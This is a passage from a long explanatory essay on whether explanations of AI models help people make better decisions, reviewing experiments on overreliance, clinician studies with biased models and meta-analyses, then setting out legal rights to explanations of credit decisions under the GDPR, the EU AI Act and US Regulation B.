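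The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot, and had practised asking questions. The extra time and practice could explain some of their advantage. The online test did not include an ordinary chatbot that answers questions without correcting the user, so the evidence against that alternative comes only from the nine interviews. The comparison between the two chatbot versions is more informative because those groups spent similar amounts of time. Telling people the limits of an explanation helped, but it was more effective to also give them what they were looking for.

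An applicant who says that less debt would improve her score is relying on common sense about lending as well as on the explanation, and she will often be right. The test still marks her wrong if she cannot get the answer from the explanation alone. This strict scoring is reasonable for measuring whether people understand an explanation, but 28.7% is not the share of participants' beliefs about the model that were true. Even with the full chatbot, participants got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, minutes after using it.

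### What the explanation leaves out

Readers can misunderstand an explanation because of their own assumptions, but an organisation can also mislead them by choosing which true facts to include. In an experiment published in 2020, experts in law and criminal justice trusted an unacceptable model more when its explanation left out the features they objected to. Their expertise did not protect them, because the explanation did not show them those features.

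An explanation can leave out an objectionable feature and still match the model's outputs perfectly if the acceptable features it lists are closely correlated with the omitted one. Checking the explanation against the outputs may therefore not reveal the omission. A reader who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs the full list of features, not just the main reasons.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

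Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people how satisfied they are, how well they understand, or how much they trust the system. Naveed and colleagues used such ratings to compare explanations of fake reviews on six qualities, including satisfaction, trust and mental effort. The ratings are easy to collect, and researchers have not agreed on an alternative. Bhatt and colleagues report that participants at their 2020 workshop found no consensus on how to evaluate an explanation, even among specialists.

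The experiments above give several reasons not to treat a high rating as a sign of understanding. People may trust an explanation with no content, and their sense of understanding can shrink when someone questions them. In the Explanation Navigator test, one group recognised more than twice as many unanswerable questions as another, but the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand. Participants who had learned the limits of the SHAP values understood them better than the group with no chatbot, yet rated them as less detailed. An organisation that chose the version rated as more detailed would have picked the one that left more people mistaken.

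The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern among professionals. Lower confidence, lower usability ratings and more scepticism tended to go with more accurate answers about the data and the model. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs further testing and doesn't establish that unpleasant tools work better. Ratings are sometimes informative. In the 2020 survey, confidence in understanding the charts correlated with accuracy at reading them (0.49). But most of those questions involved finding information on a chart, such as the third most important feature, which people can do without knowing what the scores mean.

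Defenders of ratings reply that people won't use an explanation they don't accept, however faithful it is. Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations should fit the way people already reason. Someone judging a product review considers whether its story makes sense and what the reviewer's motives might be, so a list of the words that influenced a classifier may be accurate but not help her.

*Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, an essay in The Gradient, describes a system that hardly anyone used, although it was accurate and came with technical explanations. A technology company had built it to help security analysts find firewall ports that someone had forgotten to close. The company hired the essay's author to find out why analysts weren't using it. He learned that they expected to take the blame if the system was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest its advice. Use rose sharply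 after the company let them see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and why. This is a consultant's account of his own project and includes no figures. Similarly, a participant in the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe said that government inspectors grow sceptical of a model if they cannot override it in a particular case.

It is worth finding out whether people will use an explanation, but their approval is not evidence that they have understood it. A more appealing explanation may not be what they need. The security analysts, for example, wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar advice, and better wording in the company's technical explanations would not have shown them that.

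## Whether explanations improve decisions

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers, such as past loans, and count the correct decisions. The conclusion depends on what they compare that count with.

### Person, model and explanation

A full test covers four arrangements: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's prediction, and the person with both the prediction and an explanation. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly by themselves and 78% with a model that explains its predictions. The improvement might come entirely from the predictions rather than the explanations, and the model might have diagnosed 85% correctly by itself.

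Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem throughout the earlier research. They compared eight results from studies in which people had used a model with explanations. In every case, the model would have done better alone. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
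| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income group (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

A study of loan defaults had the same outcome. On a scale where people alone score 0 and the model alone scores 1, people with the model and its explanations scored 0.682.

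An organisation may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge even if the model does better alone. It then needs to know whether people decide better with the prediction and an explanation than with only the prediction. This cannot be learned by comparing them with unaided people.

### More agreement, same accuracy

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 past applications, and the model recommends approval or refusal for each. The recommendation is right for 80 applications and wrong for 20. The officer has only two options, so she decides correctly whenever she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Explanations might change her decisions like this:

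| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
| Prediction and explanation | 70 | 14 | 84 | 76 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the model 12 more times but makes the same number of correct decisions. In six of those cases she accepts correct advice that she would otherwise have rejected, which benefits the applicants. The other six applicants lose because she no longer catches the model's mistakes, which was the reason for having her review the applications.

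In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is how often she accepts right ones and b is how often she accepts wrong ones, her accuracy is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Here b measures overreliance. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, a rise in b lowers her accuracy by only a quarter as much as an equal rise in a increases it. Suppose a persuasive but uninformative explanation makes her accept every kind of recommendation 10 percentage points more often. Then a goes from 80% to 90%, b goes from 40% to 50%, and her accuracy rises from 76% to 82%, although she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Since accuracy can improve even when an explanation hasn't helped someone spot mistakes, a study should report both acceptance rates.

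Some studies cannot show how explanations affect people's responses to incorrect advice. The experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to agree would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a real algorithm would sometimes give incorrect advice, and that agreeing with it has different implications.

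### When people can see how the model works

A person who can read the model does not have to rely on a possibly unfaithful explanation, so interpretable models ought to give her the best chance of catching mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model, a linear formula with either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas nearly always gave the same rounded price, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

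In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden followed theirs. All the groups with a model made better estimates than a group without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

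The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. The findings were less consistent for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which is not as unusual.

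Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, seeing the formula again led people to correct the price less. The formula made no significant difference among those who saw the message, and they made better estimates than people who didn't, with or without the formula.

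The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and the harm appeared on a few apartments chosen or invented to be unusual. An experienced valuer might have noticed the third bathroom at once. But the formula was a complete and correct account of the model, so a bad explanation method can't have caused the harm. The formula distracted participants from the apartment, which they needed to examine more closely.

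### When people and the model are equally good

People have few chances to improve on a model that is much more accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT law school test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each group.

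One group worked without the model. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is its estimated chance of being right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had picked out as influential. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument that a researcher wrote based on a preparation book. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by copying the model's answers.

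On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than people or the model alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

The pattern in the loan officer's table also appeared with the beer reviews and LSAT questions, though the averages did not show it. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the reviews, replacing the automatic highlights with convincing phrases that a researcher picked out by hand did not significantly improve accuracy.

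Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the model's confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make clear errors and learned to rely on it less.

The model's confidence was a demanding comparison for the highlighted words because it showed where mistakes were more likely, which the highlighted words did not. When the researchers split the 50 reviews in each set at the model's median confidence, they found only one mistake in the more confident half and seven in the other. A reader who checked more carefully when the model was unsure would therefore have focused on the reviews with most of the mistakes.

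### When the model is biased

Doctors have expertise that participants in online experiments lack, and regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

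The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps over the X-rays.

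According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline were:

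| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The drop of 9.1 points is the difference between clinicians who had no AI and clinicians who saw both biased predictions and heatmaps, though people often quote it as if the explanations had caused it. The effect of the heatmaps is the difference between seeing biased predictions with them and without them, which was a gain of 2.3 points after rounding. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so chance could easily account for it.

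Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Their interval is consistent with a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. The result also covers only one kind of explanation. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. When the explanation is a patch of colour over a bone, they have to work out most of that themselves.

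Explanations may also add little when the model is unbiased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always worked in that order, so seeing the scans a second or third time may explain some of the improvement.

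### Where an explanation draws attention

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to record what people look at while they decide, which accuracy figures do not show. They asked 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital to improve a shift schedule. A program suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse a day off. Participants accepted or declined each one, once with a short explanation under every suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

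The explanations drew attention away from the schedule. When explanations were added, the share of viewing time that participants typically spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, which is not a significant difference. Their confidence in their decisions also hardly changed.

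Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. That would save time if the suggestions were sound, but participants might miss a mistaken one, because the evidence would be in the schedule, where they now spent a smaller share of their time. The apartment experiments point to the same danger, although a formula caused the distraction in those.

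This study cannot show whether the shift of attention helps or harms, because it did not measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions. With 16 participants, it could have detected only a large change in acceptance. The suggestions came from programmed rules, so the result may not apply to explanations of a trained model.

### Results across many studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments to estimate an average effect. It measures each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

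Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (average g = −0.23). They found no significant difference in either result based on whether the AI gave explanations, and they suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide a task.

The relative ability of people and AI mattered far more than explanations did. The combination beat both when people were better alone (effect size g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments in the analysis used the same screen layout for several tasks. The AI scored 73% on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, while on the photographs they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro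 and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, an explanation would be little help to someone who lacks the knowledge to assess it.

The evidence for the finding about explanations is limited because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and the results varied widely. Explanations might help with some types of AI and hurt with others, but the researchers say they had too few studies to detect such patterns.

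A successor appeared in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results. The analysis covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. The broad pattern was the same. People and AI together had a g of 0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

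This time, experiments with AI explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers say it does not establish a cause. Comparing the results with people working alone also doesn't resolve the loan officer's problem, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation can increase the gain merely by making people agree with it more often. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated work.

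Two other meta-analyses examined explanations specifically. Haag (2025) found that people performed better with AI that provided explanations, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) reports that explanations improved performance only slightly beyond AI predictions alone. The gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the result.

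One objection is that people in these experiments have little chance to learn when a model goes wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that researchers should build learning into their experiments and test its effect. A loan officer who works with the same model for a year might learn to recognise explanations that accompany its mistakes. But Bansal and colleagues told participants after each of 50 reviews whether they had been right, and the explanations still brought no significant gain. The officer may also learn less from a year of decisions than one would expect, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

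### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Explanations can work well for some tasks even when their average effect is close to zero. In their 2023 paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered an account of when they work, which treats overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task herself, accept the model's answer, or use the explanation to check it. If checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, she has little reason to check.

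Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. A simulated AI said which exit was correct, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as the route drawn on the maze. Checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze, and these explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money was at stake.

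Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with reviews and LSAT questions, made a broader argument the same year in *In Search of Verifiability*. They hold that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets someone verify that the model's answer is correct, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

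On this account, the explanations above failed because they did not help people check the model's answer. A highlighted word in a beer review shows what influenced the model, but a reader still has to read the review to know whether the answer is right. A heatmap does not show whether a patient has pneumonia. A SHAP value of 30 for a late payment does not help an officer verify that the applicant will default, because nobody can verify that on the day of the decision.

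The officer can check some things, however. If the explanation links the late payment to an entry in a bank statement, she can see in a minute whether the payment was late and whether the bank was at fault. Without the link, she might have to read a year of statements. This check verifies one fact behind the prediction, but not the prediction itself. When experts cannot check a single prediction, they can compare many past predictions with what happened, which is close to the verification that Afroogh and colleagues recommend. The officer would then know how often the model is right, but not whether it is right about this applicant.

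Experiments using LSAT questions have had mixed results. In the 2026 experiment on calibrated reliance described earlier, explanations that readers could check against the question helped them correct the AI's wrong answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, an argument for the model's answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. The comparison group also saw the model's confidence. The researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, including wrong ones, in the same tone. People could have checked those arguments too but often did not, which suggests that easy checking is necessary but may not be enough.

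An explanation that is easy to check can also lead people to overlook the rest of the case. An officer who verifies the one late payment that the explanation mentions may feel she has reviewed the file and miss an error in the recorded debt. This problem doesn't arise with the maze because the route contains everything that matters, but explanations of decisions about people rarely do.

### Asking for a judgement first

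Another approach is to change when people see the model's advice. In the 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are measures meant to make people think before accepting the advice. The first asked people for their own decision before showing them the AI's, the second made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals lower in carbohydrates.

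These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations that appeared at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A lender that introduced such a design could therefore expect complaints, and the officers most inclined to accept advice without thinking might improve least.

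The third apartment experiment gives indirect support. Participants estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the model, using

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

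Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million scores 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw a simple model's formula and people who were given a complex model with its formula hidden. Making a first judgement therefore removed a harm without making people follow good advice more closely. The experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as a shorter training phase, so the first judgement may not be the only reason the harm disappeared.

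The main drawback of asking officers for a first judgement is the time it takes. If an officer needs five minutes per application, 100 applications take more than eight hours, which may be most of the time the model was supposed to save. A lender could ask only when the model is unsure or the application is unusual. In the experiments with reviews, asking for a first judgement on the half where the model was less confident would have covered seven of its eight mistakes with half the effort.

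Asking officers for a first judgement when the model is unsure depends on confidence figures that match how often the model is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures before using them. A biased model may also be confidently wrong about the people it treats unfairly, so the software would not prompt the officer to think about those cases. Leaving officers to interpret the model's uncertainty is also risky. In the nurse-scheduling study, participants often misread the shaded bands showing a forecast's uncertainty, and were less confident in their decisions with the bands than without them. Software avoids that problem if it uses the confidence figure to decide when to ask for a first judgement.

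### Showing evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller's 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes that systems show evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. A loan officer leaning towards approval could see that the applicant's steady income supports it and a late payment counts against it. The officer could then ask for the same evidence about refusal. Miller argues that this is closer to how people make decisions than a recommendation they can only accept or reject.

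Bansal and colleagues had tested a simpler version in which the model still gave its answer but highlighted words supporting both answers. In a pilot, people relied on wrong advice less with these explanations than with highlights for the model's answer only. In the main experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers also tried highlighting words for both answers only when the model was unsure. This made people less likely to follow the model in those cases but did not significantly increase their accuracy.

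*Towards the New XAI*, a 2024 paper by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, tested Miller's own idea, with more encouraging results. Participants who saw evidence for and against each option, but no recommendation, decided more accurately than people who got a recommendation, and relied on the model less. They also rejected or overlooked somewhat more good advice.

Withholding the model's answer loses more accuracy when the model is better. On the fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% when they saw the AI's answer. If they had needed to work out the answer from the evidence themselves, they would probably have lost some of those 14 points. The approach also takes more reading. If the system takes the evidence from the model, the model's bias will affect both sides of the list, and the officer may find a balanced presentation harder to doubt than a plain recommendation.

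## What the law requires an explanation to contain

An explanation that does nothing for a loan officer's accuracy may still be one that the lender owes the applicant by law. Some laws apply only if no person took part in the decision, several make the applicant ask, and Australia's requires only a general statement to the public. These are the main duties as they will stand in December 2026:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person gets | Position in December 2026 |
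|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, the logic of the decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force, but may bind almost nobody until December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | The specific main reasons | In force |
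| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement | On request, the logic and how the business used the output | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences the decision | A plain description within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge delays it |
| Quebec private-sector privacy act | Fully automated | On request, the data used and the main reasons and factors | In force |
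| Australian Privacy Act | Fully or largely automated, with significant effects | A general statement in the privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |
| UK data protection law | Fully automated, with significant effects | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | In force, with a statutory code planned |

### The EU's right to information about the logic

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract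 or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

To do any of that, she needs to know something about how the organisation reached the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give her the same information when it obtains her data, even if she does not ask for it.

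The word "solely" lets a lender argue that a person made the decision if an officer signs off every refusal, even if she nearly always accepts the model's recommendation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed part of this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The agency can then owe the explanation, which is sensible because it knows how it calculated the score and the lender may not.

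### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main judgment on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

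The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in her score. In 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient. The company still told her nothing more, and when she asked the city council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the council declined. She challenged the council's decision in a second court, which noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly be the reason she was refused the contract.

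The second court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. He said she needed at least the data about her that the company had processed, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all this.

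The Court of Justice held that it entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because she would not understand it well enough to contest the decision. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The company also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had disclosed.

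For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation. For the credit model, it might read: "We used your payment record for the past year and your total debt. You had a late payment and high debt, which gave you a score of 60, and we refuse scores of 40 or more. Without the late payment, you would have scored 20. With low debt, you would have scored 30." The applicant learns which data the lender used and has something to contest.

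An explanation of a model with only two features can easily be both short and complete. With 300 features, the lender has to choose between the two, because a full list would not be concise and a short one would leave out data that affected the score. The judgment does not resolve this conflict or mention SHAP, LIME or any other method. But the words "actually applied" make it hard to defend a clear but wrong explanation, so a lender that relies on a post-hoc method needs evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model, as well as a well-written letter.

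The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

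The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. CK can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, but an applicant who suspects that an explanation misdescribes the model will usually need an authority or a court to examine the model, which is slow. The Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and the Court's judgment came more than five years later.

### What the AI Act adds

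Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, cover explanations for the people who use "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Neither article prescribes a method for explaining output. The articles give loan applicants no direct rights, but a lender that bought its model may need the provider's information to explain a decision to an applicant.

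Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025), a lawyer's conference presentation, calls this the only right that the Act gives to affected people. It applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The article excludes one category on that list, critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

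The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If a loan officer considers a model's prediction and refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. A patient generally cannot use Article 86 to ask about a diagnosis, because diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and such devices fall under a different annex from the one Article 86 covers.

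In July 2026, shortly before the high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed most of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, because the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislature's reasons for the delay, which are late technical standards and late national authorities, and confirms that the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation under Article 86 has therefore formally applied since that date.

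Probably no one can use it yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which the Omnibus postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model in use in December 2026, because the start date will still be in the future. Public authorities, however, must bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030.

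The wording of Article 111 favours the lender. An applicant could fairly reply that the legislature intended Article 86 to apply, because it had the chance to postpone the article and did not, which would be pointless if the article bound nobody. Until a court or authority decides, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

### How an attribution becomes a listed reason

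American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires notices from employers, landlords, insurers and others who act against someone because of a credit report.

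Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary to the regulation sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit. The CDIA, the trade association of the American credit-reporting industry, quotes this last rule in its account of the bureau's guidance.

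A lender with a complex model can turn attributions into reasons by calculating each feature's contribution to the applicant's score, dropping the features that counted in her favour, and sorting the rest by size. It then keeps the top few and replaces each with a phrase from a prepared list. Suppose an American lender uses the credit model. SHAP attributes 30 points to the late payment and 20 to the debt when the reference is an applicant with neither problem, so the notice would list "late payment in the past year" and "amount of debt".

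A lender can easily choose the wrong phrase. The checklist in Regulation B's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which sounds similar to high debt. Giving it as the reason would be false, because the model has no feature for income. An applicant who read it might look for a better-paid job, which would not change her score of 60.

The ranking is less settled than it looks in the notice, because it depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. In the credit model, the people who only just pass have a late payment and low debt, and score 30. She differs from them only in her debt, so debt is the sole reason. Compared with the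 average of all four cases, assuming they are equally common, the late payment contributes 17.5 points and the debt 12.5, so the late payment comes first.

The official commentary allows both comparisons, although it was written for simpler scoring systems, in which each factor earns its own points. The credit model's 20-point interaction belongs to neither factor alone. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but does not explain how to apply that test to a model with interactions. Listing both reasons is safest here, because removing either problem would have got her approved, and a notice that named only one could omit a principal reason.

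When both a model and a loan officer assess applications, the reasons must come from the stage that caused the refusal. If the application passes the model and the officer then rejects it, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a middle band and the officer refuses after her own review, the lender must give reasons from both the model and the officer. A lender that sends every refused applicant the top SHAP values will sometimes send the wrong reasons, even if the values accurately explain the model's score.

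An American lender's notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The refused applicant would see two short phrases, with no score, no limit and no indication that low debt alone would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual explanation in Europe could include all of this. But if a European lender mentioned only her debt, she might not learn of a wrongly recorded late payment, which the American notice would have listed.

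### The withdrawn circulars

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed lenders that use complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model makes them hard to identify, and that not understanding the model was no defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

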